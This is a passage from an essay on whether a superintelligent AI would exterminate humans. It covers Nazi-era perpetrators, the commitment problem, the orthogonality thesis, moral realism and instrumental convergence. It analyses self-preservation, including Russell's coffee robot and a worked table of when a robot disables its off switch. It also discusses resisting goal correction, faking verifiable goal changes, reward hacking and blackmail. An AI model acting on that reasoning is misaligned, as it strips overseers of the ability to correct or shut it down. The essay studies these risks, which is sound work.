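If intelligence protected people from murderous beliefs, we would expect few clever people among the Nazis. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Aaronson thinks this is roughly what happened. He accepts that some Nazis had PhDs and professorships but calls them "mostly mediocrities, second-raters full of resentment for their first-rate colleagues", with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions.

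Educated people were common among the organisers of the Holocaust. Eight of the fifteen men at the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where officials coordinated the killing of Europe's Jews, had doctorates. So did nine of the seventeen leading officers of Einsatzgruppe A, one of four mobile killing units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union. Otto Rasch, who commanded another of the units, had two doctorates. The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 leaders of the Reich Security Main Office, which ran the Gestapo and the killing units, and found that about two-thirds had university degrees and a third had doctorates.

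In *Doctors Under Hitler* (1989), the historian Michael Kater calculates that about 45 per cent of German doctors joined the Nazi party, compared with roughly one in seven adults overall. Joining could help a doctor's career, and the expulsion of Jewish doctors left jobs to fill, so doctors who joined didn't necessarily believe in Nazism. But doctors also ran the programme that gassed about 70,000 psychiatric and disabled patients in 1940 and 1941.

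None of this refutes Aaronson, who was writing about great scientists, not all graduates. A German law doctorate was a common qualification for ambitious officials and didn't require brilliance. But the Nazi leaders were not stupid. The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested 21 of the Nuremberg defendants, and their IQs ranged from 106 to 143, with an average of 128. The banker Hjalmar Schacht, whom the court acquitted, scored highest.

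The list of exceptions is also longer than Aaronson suggests. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, publicly supported Hitler as early as 1924. They fit the description of resentful men but were not mediocrities. The mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, whose ideas are still used, led a student boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures. Konrad Lorenz, who later won a Nobel Prize for research on animal behaviour, joined the Nazi Party in 1938. Heisenberg never joined, and an SS newspaper attacked him for defending Einstein's physics, but he still worked on Germany's nuclear programme during the war.

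A bigger problem with using the scientists as evidence is that many of them had self-interested reasons to oppose the Nazis. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, restates Aaronson's observation as an argument that intelligence brings moral insight, before rejecting the conclusion, and notes that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria. But many of them were Jewish or had Jewish families, and the regime dismissed them from their posts. Einstein, for example, had reason to oppose a government that wanted him dead, even without exceptional moral insight. A fair test would include only scientists whom the Nazis would have welcomed. Some, such as Max von Laue, opposed the regime, but many adapted to it.

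Aaronson also sees the Allied victory as a sign that the more moral side attracted the cleverer people. But the Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union, which had killed millions of its own citizens and did most of the fighting against the German army. Aaronson cites Pol Pot as a persecutor of intellectuals, but Pol Pot's head of state, Khieu Samphan, had a doctorate in economics from Paris.

Great scientists may have been less likely than other people to support the Nazis, but there are too few of them, and too many other explanations, to be confident that intelligence was the reason. It is clearer that intelligent people increased the regime's capacity to kill, whatever they thought of its aims. Lawyers defined who counted as a Jew, officials scheduled the trains, and engineers at the firm Topf and Sons designed ovens for Auschwitz. One of the engineers applied for a patent on a design that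 would burn bodies continuously. But Rwanda's killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, mostly with machetes, clubs and guns, so extermination doesn't need advanced technology if enough people take part.

### The commitment problem

Two sides can fight even if both are rational and neither hates the other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon points out that war is wasteful, so there should usually be a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may not reach it is the commitment problem: a side that is growing stronger can't guarantee it will keep its promises once it no longer has to.

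Suppose an established power and a rising power both want a valley. The established power has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but will have only a 30% chance in ten years. The winner takes the whole valley, and each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the valley's value at the time of the war. The next ten years account for a fifth of the valley's total value.

If the established power attacks now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the total value. If it waits, the most it can get for the first ten years is the entire valley, worth 0.2. After that, the rising power could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of what remains by fighting, so it won't leave its rival more than 0.4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the established power does better by attacking. In general, it attacks if

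p₁ − c > s + (1 − s)(p₂ + c),

where p₁ and p₂ are its chances of winning now and later, c is each side's cost of war, and s is the share of the value that comes before the balance of power shifts.

A permanent split of 65 per cent to 35 would be better for both sides than a war now. The established power would get 0.65 instead of 0.6, and the rising power would get 0.35 instead of 0.2. But in ten years the rising power could get 0.6 by fighting, so its promise to settle for 0.35 isn't believable. Even if the promise is sincere, the rising power can't prove that its future leaders will keep it.

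The established power in this example attacks because it wants the valley and can't rely on the agreement. If the rising power expects the attack, it has a reason to strike first, which makes the established power's fears more reasonable. Neither side gains anything from the other's suffering.

The calculation explains war more easily than extermination, because a winner can often disarm the losers. But surrender is a promise that the defeated or their children may break by rebelling once they are stronger. Two days after his speech about duty, Himmler told a meeting of party leaders that he had decided to kill Jewish children as well as adults so that the children would not grow up to take revenge. His reasoning followed the logic of the commitment problem, but it began from a delusion, because the Jews had never been a danger to Germany.

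In Rwanda, Hutu extremists faced a real rival. A peace agreement in 1993 would have given the Tutsi-led rebels 40 per cent of the soldiers and half the officers in a merged army. The extremists feared what the rebels might do with that power, and many would also have lost their own positions. A United Nations force of about 2,500 was supposed to help both sides trust the agreement, but two weeks after the genocide began, the Security Council voted to cut it to 270. Killing Tutsi civilians didn't protect the extremists, since the rebels won the war in July 1994.

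Solutions to the commitment problem include outside enforcement, making the shift in power more gradual, and giving the weaker side something it can defend. Where none of these is available, the problem can arise between any agents with conflicting goals, and some researchers apply it to humans and AI.

### What each motive requires

The table separates human motives that depend on feelings evolution gave us from those that would make sense to any agent with a goal. An evolved drive is a desire such as the wish for status, although an agent might conceivably learn a substitute. A sense of self here means caring about one's own survival, standing or history for its own sake, not only as a means to a goal.

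| Motive | Does it require an evolved drive? | Does it require a sense of self? | Are a goal and a rival enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and resources | No | No | Yes, if the victims occupy or use something the goal needs |
| Fear of a future threat, including the commitment problem | No, although the emotion of fear evolved | No, since the agent may be protecting its goal | Yes, if the rival could later obstruct the goal |
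| Dominance and status | Yes, or a learned substitute, if wanted for their own sake | Yes, if wanted for their own sake | Only if a fearsome reputation deters opponents |
| Revenge | Yes, or a learned substitute, if the aim is to make someone suffer | Usually, since the wrong was done to oneself or one's group | Only as a policy of retaliation that deters attacks |
| Obedience | No | No | An order is enough, even without a rival |
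| Career | Usually, since people want money and respect | Yes | Only if promotion brings power that the goal needs |
| Ideology or moral duty | No, although moral emotions strengthen it in humans | No | Yes, if the goal itself rules out the victims' existence |

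## Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

Several of the motives behind human exterminations require only a goal and an obstacle to it, so a machine could have them too. But a superintelligence might understand better than any human that killing people is wrong, and refuse for that reason. How likely this is depends on how closely intelligence, moral understanding and the wish to act morally are connected.

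### What people expect of a clever machine

In the nine studies reported in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026), British adults consistently expected higher intelligence to go with better morals. The 3,895 participants read about an AI called OmegaAI or, in some studies, a man called Tom, and rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous the AI or the man would be. Each study was preregistered, meaning that its plan was recorded in advance.

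The later studies defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. They separated moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and be fair. In one study, 362 people read that a breakthrough had raised Tom or OmegaAI from very low to superhuman intelligence. On a seven-point scale, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for both, while ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about 2 points, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

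In the last study, participants expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Some of the rise in moral motivation may come from the starting point, because a very stupid machine may not seem to have any motives. But participants seemed to believe that a machine that got better at pursuing any goal would come to care more about people.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

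According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, because an agent could have almost any combination of intelligence and final goals. Bostrom writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary".

Bostrom allows for a few exceptions by saying that "more or less" any level of intelligence can be combined with "more or less" any final goal. A very simple system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

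An agent can also be very good at achieving irrational goals. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

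The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. A car with any engine can be any colour, but sports cars are red more often than hearses are. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply that every combination of intelligence and goal would be easy to build. Myers and Everett point out that it is also compatible with intelligent machines usually having good goals.

The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* quotes two versions that go further, both from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The weak version is only that at least one possible agent design pursues a goal like making paperclips. The strong version is that giving an intelligent agent such a goal involves no extra difficulty. Neither version implies that all goals are equally probable, but another forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, criticizes some of the wording in this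 debate for suggesting that they are.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, a summary of the paper, concludes only that a machine's high intelligence doesn't entitle us to presume it is moral, so we have to find out its goals directly. That is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence couldn't want to kill people, but it leaves open whether one would.

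### Reflecting on one's own goals

People sometimes think about their goals and change them, so a superintelligence could presumably do the same. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, build an objection on this. Its main steps are:

1. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, like a human's but greater.
2. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them, including on ethical grounds.
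3. A superintelligence could therefore realise that a goal wasn't worth killing everyone for, and give it up.

Müller and Cannon accept that the orthogonality thesis holds for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They compare this to a foot soldier who finds clever ways to follow orders, whereas a general also decides which battles are worth fighting. A program that only searches for good moves in the board game Go threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the board and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think of this couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

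Dung replies that a superintelligence may be capable of moral reasoning and still not care about it. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any philosopher without wanting to act on their conclusions.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) explains why a machine might keep its final goal even after reflecting on it. Suppose a machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, because it has no other standard. Switching to ecosystems would produce fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal.

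A machine built to maximize paperclips would change its goal if that produced more paperclips. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to smash the machine, and any paperclips the AI comes across, unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine agrees, the AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine accepts and rewrites its goal without any moral insight.

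Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to accept it. A superintelligence could consider whether the Moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would make it less likely to believe that. Similarly, a machine that measured everything by Go victories could understand the claim that killing all humans is bad and still reject it as false by that measure.

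This reply works well for a machine with a single, definite final goal, but a real machine may not have one. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its real final goal. He later admitted that this answer was slightly circular, because it assumes that such fixed goals are possible. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), Lincoln Cannon (not Müller's co-author) points out that people and even existing computer programs have competing goals and adjust their behaviour to the context.

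An agent with several motives can use one of them to judge another. A smoker who loves her children may give up cigarettes for their sake. A machine with mixed motives might likewise give up a harmful project, but only if at least one of its motives favoured the people the project would harm. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, suggests that conflicting goals could leave a superintelligence unable to act.

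### Learning morals along with everything else

In Dung's account, the philosopher Peter Railton argues that most systems that become highly intelligent will also become sensitive to moral considerations. His reason is that learning about the world and learning moral values depend on each other, since both require an agent to notice which features of a situation matter and respond to them. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that damage to one kind of learning goes with damage to the other. If he is right, removing a system's moral sensitivity would seriously impair its intelligence. Because his claim is about what is likely, it could be true even if the orthogonality thesis is too.

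Dung again answers that moral ability isn't moral motivation. This is a good reply if Railton means only that intelligent systems will be skilled at recognising what is right. If Railton means that they will also learn to care about it, Dung needs a separate reason to think that a system could have the skill without caring. Research on humans provides one, since people who are callous and lack remorse are on average only slightly less intelligent than others. The two kinds of learning must therefore be fairly loosely connected in humans.

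Dung's own reason comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible under a rule its developers choose. Developers can train the same kind of system to excel under very different rules, even foolish ones. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead, and its aim became no more sensible as its skill improved.

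But a boat race is a narrow task, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex, real-world problems under almost any reward. A system rewarded only for a game score would have little reason to learn medicine or law. If only certain rewards can produce broad ability, the goals of broadly able machines will be less varied than the orthogonality thesis suggests. Those goals might still not be good, because a reward for curiosity might produce broad ability as well as a reward for helping people. Dung also doubts that the argument covers systems trained in other ways, since it is harder to say what their final goals would be, if they have any.

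### If there are moral facts

The most ambitious argument for a moral superintelligence comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. Both Häggström and Dung discuss it. It has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are objectively true, whatever anyone thinks of them. This view is moral realism.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover which moral claims are true.
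3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. This view is moral internalism.

A superintelligence would then know what it ought to do and be motivated to do it. To conclude that it would spare humanity, we must also assume that morality forbids killing us and that the machine's moral motivation would be stronger than any opposing motive.

Each premise is respectable, but philosophers don't often hold both. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent of specialists would hold both. The true share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to be externalists, who think a person can sincerely judge something wrong without feeling any motivation to avoid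 it.

Many internalists hold only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or rational, and a machine might be neither in the relevant sense. Dung nevertheless accepts the strong version for the sake of argument and asks what it implies about amoralists, who understand ethics perfectly but are completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists accept that someone could behave like this, but deny that such a person is making sincere moral judgements.

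Internalism therefore doesn't protect us from an amoral machine. Defining a true friend as someone who would never betray us wouldn't make betrayal any rarer. If a friend did betray us, we would only have to conclude that they had never been a true one. Likewise, if a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalism would imply that the announcement was insincere, but the theory wouldn't have prevented the deaths.

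*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* includes a more cautious version of the argument. Intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and believing that something is wrong tends to motivate them not to do it, though other motives may outweigh this. The post concludes that a superintelligence would probably be moral. One commenter objects that these tendencies may be too weak to make the conclusion likely. If three steps each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before, the chance that all three held would be 34 per cent. A machine might also become able to overpower humanity well before it was intelligent enough to discover moral truths.

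Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis would hold even if moral beliefs could motivate by themselves. A strong enough desire for something else could override them, as when people eat meat despite believing it is wrong. An agent might also be very good at planning but lack whatever faculty a full understanding of morality requires.

Finally, the true morality might not favour our survival. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments for human extinction as the best ethical outcome, though they don't advocate it. Häggström recalls that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), considered what would follow if only pleasure mattered. A superintelligence would then have a moral reason to convert all matter, including our bodies, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and give up the other hundred billion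 or so galaxies. A machine that refused this compromise would exterminate us for moral reasons, not out of self-interest.

Häggström calls the required combination of metaethical views a "tall order" but doesn't rule it out. Someone who gave those views a 20 per cent chance of being true, and who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at zero if they were true and 10 per cent if they were false, should estimate the overall risk at 8 per cent. Häggström also suggests that a machine that kept revising its goals might settle on one of several stable sets of values, rather than keeping its original goals or arriving at a single true morality. Its developers would then need to start it close enough to a good set for it to end up there.

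### Three routes from intelligence to kindness

*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers three ways intelligence might make an agent kinder, and argues that people can't rely on any of them without deliberately designing the machine to be kind.

An agent may treat others well because doing so benefits it. This motive depends on the others being able to reward or punish the agent, and humans may be unable to do either to a superintelligence. According to Lincoln Cannon, Fox used people's treatment of horses to illustrate the problem in a talk. Cannon objected that the animal rights movement has become more influential even though animals can't punish anyone. That is true, but the activists value animals for their own sake, which is a different reason for kindness than self-interest.

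An agent may also acquire a lasting disposition to be kind because others will deal only with agents they can trust. Bostrom describes how a machine could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others inspect its workings to verify the change. Others could then trust its promises even as it grew stronger. This would work only if people could read the machine's goals reliably, and if the machine wanted something from them while they were still strong enough to bargain. If it could fake the change, it would get the benefits without becoming any kinder.

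Or an agent may come to value human welfare for its own sake, as some people do when they learn to care about strangers. A machine that already had other final goals would usually have a reason to resist this change, just as the paperclip machine would refuse to switch to preserving ecosystems. According to Cannon, Fox added that humans could survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms, so most complex goals would be incompatible with our welfare. A goal chosen at random would therefore probably turn out badly for us. But developers don't choose goals at random, so Fox's argument is weak evidence about the goals of machines that people build.

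### Whether growing wiser means growing kinder

Some people become kinder as they learn more and reflect on their lives. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares discuss whether AIs would do the same in *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer "probably not", because they think this tendency is specific to humans. Aaronson's observation that few great scientists supported the Nazis is open to the same reply, since all those scientists were human.

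Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish what an agent wants from what it wants to want. A man who enjoys cruel jokes may wish he didn't, and over the years that wish may make him kinder, because he already wants to be kind. They expect a machine's wishes about its own desires to be as strange as the desires themselves, so reflection would move it in some other direction. If its only goal were to make tiny titanium cubes, more intelligence would just make it better at making them.

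This argument is a persuasive explanation of why wisdom alone isn't enough, but the claim that a machine's wishes would be strange needs separate evidence. A machine that learned from people might start with enough concern for them that reflection would strengthen that concern.

The forum post *Are We Their Chimps?* argues for something similar. Its author, who works with advanced AI, expects a superintelligence with extensive knowledge to identify with humans, somewhat as we identify with chimpanzees, because it would see us as its precursors and share memories with us. The author also expects it to want to preserve itself, and to protect humans because it would regard them as part of itself. The author doesn't claim this would happen without careful design.

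One commenter replied that chimpanzees "don't have a lot of rights". The author cited Jane Goodall, who spent decades studying chimpanzees and campaigning for them. Another commenter doubted that exceptional intelligence was her reason, arguing that top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists and that most clever people care little about chimpanzees' rights. The author answered that humans have limited attention and must choose what to care about, whereas a superintelligence could care about much more.

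Chimpanzees are endangered largely because people hunt them and clear their forests for farms, timber and mines, so more attention alone would not save them. Someone who thought about chimpanzees all day would still have to give up some of that land. A superintelligence could likewise be fond of humans and still take what people need to live, if it wanted something else more.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor and much of their biology, while people are building AI out of software and data. Identifying with a group also doesn't guarantee protecting it, since people identify with other people and still kill them. One commenter thought it was an open question whether humans will act together to preserve humanity. The author responded by supposing a much stronger bond, like a mother's with her child. Such a bond might well protect us, but the post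 doesn't show that it would develop.

### Values learned from human writing

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a more detailed reason to expect machines to share human values. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word in billions of human-written texts. Because the writers had values as well as knowledge, the models absorb both. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "wrong". Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. A model asked to design a better paperclip factory wouldn't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

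This is a good argument that a language model's goals won't be completely arbitrary, but a less convincing one that they are guaranteed to be good. Heylighen thinks the training texts are unlikely to include criminal plans, but crime novels, court records and military histories are full of them. A model that can predict what a kind person would write can do the same for a murderer. Heylighen accepts that models need further training to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, that users sometimes get round this training, and that a model might resort to blackmail to help its user. Developers would hardly need to add such safeguards if good values always came with knowledge.

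Heylighen also argues that no intelligence could work without a rich set of values, because values direct its attention to what matters. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so 60 turns allow 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, far too many for any computer to check. The real world offers many more possibilities than chess. In Heylighen's view, a machine that cared only about paperclips would therefore be unable to narrow down its options and would never become powerful enough to exterminate anyone.

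Chess itself is a counterexample, because AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became superhuman at the game without human values. It played against itself with winning as its only goal, and learned which moves were worth considering instead of examining every sequence. Heylighen replies to such examples that these shortcuts usually work only for a particular kind of problem. Dung leaves open a question close to whether a machine could learn what matters in the world at large without also learning what matters to people.

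Today's more capable models tend to agree more with human moral judgements. Heylighen takes this as a sign that moral reasoning improves along with reasoning in general. Myers and Everett attribute it largely to safety training, in which people reward models for acceptable answers and test them for dangerous ones. They note that equally capable models don't show the same agreement if developers skip this training or someone later removes it.

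## Whether a mind that did not evolve would be selfish

Intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine will have good goals, but a machine might lack some of the worst human ones. People want to outlive their rivals, outrank them and get even with them, probably because such desires helped their ancestors to reproduce. A machine has no such ancestors, so several well-known scientists think that people who fear a murderous superintelligence are picturing a ruthless human.

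### The argument from evolution

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, complains that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". A later essay addresses the inference from human history, that people have exterminated less intelligent animals and so a cleverer machine would exterminate people. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, answers that this confuses intelligence with motivation. Zador and LeCun make almost the same case in Scientific American. Their shared argument has four premises:

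1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal.
2. Humans want to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, favoured ancestors who wanted these things.
3. Machines don't go through natural selection, so they have only the goals that people give them.
4. People have no good reason to give a machine a desire to dominate.

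They conclude that a highly intelligent machine would be unlikely to try to take over.

Bostrom and others who fear AI accept the first premise too, since it is close to the orthogonality thesis. It also creates a problem for Pinker. Some people worry that a machine told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level might flood a town to do it. Pinker replies that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what its users meant. But if, as Pinker puts it, "being smart is not the same as wanting something", a machine could understand what people meant without wanting to do it. Pinker's other reply, that engineers would test the machine before giving it control of anything important, doesn't have this problem.

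The second premise is plausible. Pinker attributes despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on brain circuits that respond to testosterone, and asks why so few people imagine an AI that develops "along female lines". Men commit most murders but are no more intelligent than women on average, so intelligence can't explain the difference in murder rates. Female animals also kill when it benefits them, as dominant meerkats do, but that behavior is also a product of evolution.

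The third premise is weaker, because training or competition between AI systems might also produce a desire for power. Pinker claimed in 2015 that AI was progressing slowly enough to leave plenty of time for precautions. That claim now looks wrong, but the argument about motives doesn't depend on it.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a machine needn't want survival or dominance for its own sake. It might still want them as a means to something else.

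### The robot that fetches coffee

Instrumental convergence is the claim that an agent with almost any final goal would have reason to improve itself, preserve itself and its goals, and acquire resources. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises these instrumental goals, which Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro identified. Russell illustrates self-preservation with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

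Russell, LeCun and Zador argued about this on Facebook in 2019, and a reader preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a simple decision problem in which a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the chance that the human would switch it off, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, although nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct.

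In Russell's example, pressing the button costs the robot nothing. Suppose instead that protecting itself has a price. A robot scores 1 for delivering a cup of coffee and nothing for anything else, including its own survival. There is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, so if it leaves its off switch alone it can expect to score 0.9. If it stops to disable the switch, there is a 2 per cent chance that it will spoil the coffee, so it can expect to score 0.98. It therefore disables the switch. In general, it will do so if

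p × V > c,

where p is the chance that somebody switches it off, V is the value of the work it still has to do, and c is the cost of disabling the switch. Changing the numbers can reverse the decision:

| Situation | Expected score if it leaves the switch alone | Expected score if it disables the switch | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cup, 10% risk of shutdown | 0.90 | 0.98 | Disables it |
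| One cup, 1% risk | 0.99 | 0.98 | Leaves it |
| One cup, 10% risk, and a second robot would finish the job with 95% reliability | 0.995 | 0.98 | Leaves it |
| One cup, 10% risk, and a 30% chance that people notice the tampering and stop the robot | 0.90 | 0.69 | Leaves it |
| One cup, 10% risk, and a penalty of half a cup for tampering | 0.90 | 0.48 | Leaves it |
| 1,000 cups, 1% risk of shutdown before the first | 990 | 999.98 | Disables it |
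| 1,000 cups, 1% risk, and the same penalty | 990 | 999.48 | Disables it |

The coffee robot protects itself only so that the coffee arrives, not because it values itself, so it would not resist being replaced by a second robot that would deliver the coffee.

Several of these changes correspond to replies that LeCun and Zador gave Russell. LeCun pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself (V is then zero). He also proposed adding safeguards to the robot's objective, like the penalty in the table. Zador objected that attacking humans is risky because they might retaliate. These are good replies for a single cup, but with 1,000 cups to deliver, the robot loses ten cups on average from a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, so a penalty of half a cup no longer deters it.

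LeCun thought that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, any more than they would build a car without brakes. Russell answered that Facebook had already given a powerful system the wrong objective by having it maximise clicks. LeCun replied that the company had since changed the objective. But people can correct a machine's goal only if the machine lets them, and a robot that protects its off switch so that it can fetch coffee has a similar reason to stop anyone from changing its goal.

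LeCun also argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones. As evidence, he cited orangutans, which are clever but solitary and don't try to dominate others. But a solitary animal has little to gain from dominance, so this example doesn't show how hard an agent would pursue something that was very useful to it.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, suggested that the two sides differed partly over how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of giving machines the right goals, while Russell would not accept even the remaining risk to humanity's existence.

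### Three things people call selfish

An agent has self-regard if it values its own existence or welfare as an end in itself. It shows self-protection if it guards its existence as a means to something else. It shows disregard if it gives no weight to what happens to others. The three are easy to confuse because a selfish person often shows them all.

A paperclip maximiser has no regard for itself or for others. It would protect itself only for as long as that led to more paperclips. It would let a better paperclip-making machine replace it, and when it ran out of other metal, it would turn its own body into paperclips.

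A soldier ant, one of the large workers that defend a colony, may die fighting an intruder. It shows no sign of self-regard and does little to protect itself. It serves its nestmates but has no regard for ants from other colonies. Natural selection produced this behaviour because a worker passes on its genes mainly by helping its relatives. Evolution therefore doesn't always make individuals selfish, and a colony of self-sacrificing ants can still destroy neighbouring colonies.

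A suicide bomber who expects no reward in an afterlife might still hide from the police before the attack, because an early arrest would not help the cause. This is self-protection, but someone who plans to die for a cause has little self-regard. The bomber may love friends and family, and may want the victims dead, which is worse than disregarding them.

Any of the three could kill without self-regard. The argument from evolution gives good reason to doubt that a machine would have self-regard unless its makers or its training gave it some. But much of human kindness also comes from evolution, so the argument gives no reason to expect a machine to care about others. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) traces human values to human thought and culture and to emotions we share with other mammals, including love, attachment, anger and territoriality. A machine without anger and territoriality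 might also lack love and attachment.

Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it for dinner. The robot does this because it doesn't know what the animal means to the family, not out of malice or for its own gain.

Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued that an "evil" superintelligence would need traits such as acquisitiveness and vengeance, which no programmer would bother to include. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, replies that a bulldozer with its throttle wedged open can wreck a city without feeling anything. This shows that harm doesn't require emotion. But a bulldozer doesn't stop anyone from releasing its throttle, and a machine would need some reason to resist being shut off.

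### How strong the reasons for seeking power are

An agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

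A prediction of catastrophe needs the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A machine might not value these things, but instrumental convergence can't establish that, because it is a claim about the machine's final goals.

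In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about Sia, a superintelligence whose desires are completely random. In a single decision between two options, she would be equally likely to prefer either. Over a series of decisions, she would have some biases, including one towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose A. She could end up with A after keeping her desires, B after keeping them, or A after changing them. If each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

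Gallow also finds biases towards options that leave less to chance and options that lead to more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. If Sia wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay the delivery. The bias towards more choices can even favour risking death. If a safe option ends a game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice, an agent with random desires will tend to favour the roulette.

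Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* An agent that stays alive can do nothing, which leads to roughly the same outcomes as dying, or it can do other things. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to prefer survival than death. Tarsney and Gallow reach different results largely because Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, while Gallow's agent, Sia, may also care about how she gets there. For example, she might prefer calculating the digits of pi to stopping so she can use humanity's atoms for something else.

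Thorstad mainly criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which relies on counting possibilities. In a simplified version, an agent can enter either an "off" state or one of nine others. If its favourite state is random, it will prefer to stay on nine times out of ten. Thorstad then replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 81 states, the same reasoning implies that the agent will prefer Dreamland nine times out of ten, so there would be an easy way to make machines harmless. Counting states is probably a poor guide to what a machine will want, because developers train machines towards particular goals instead of choosing goals at random. That makes Gallow's reassuring results a poor guide too.

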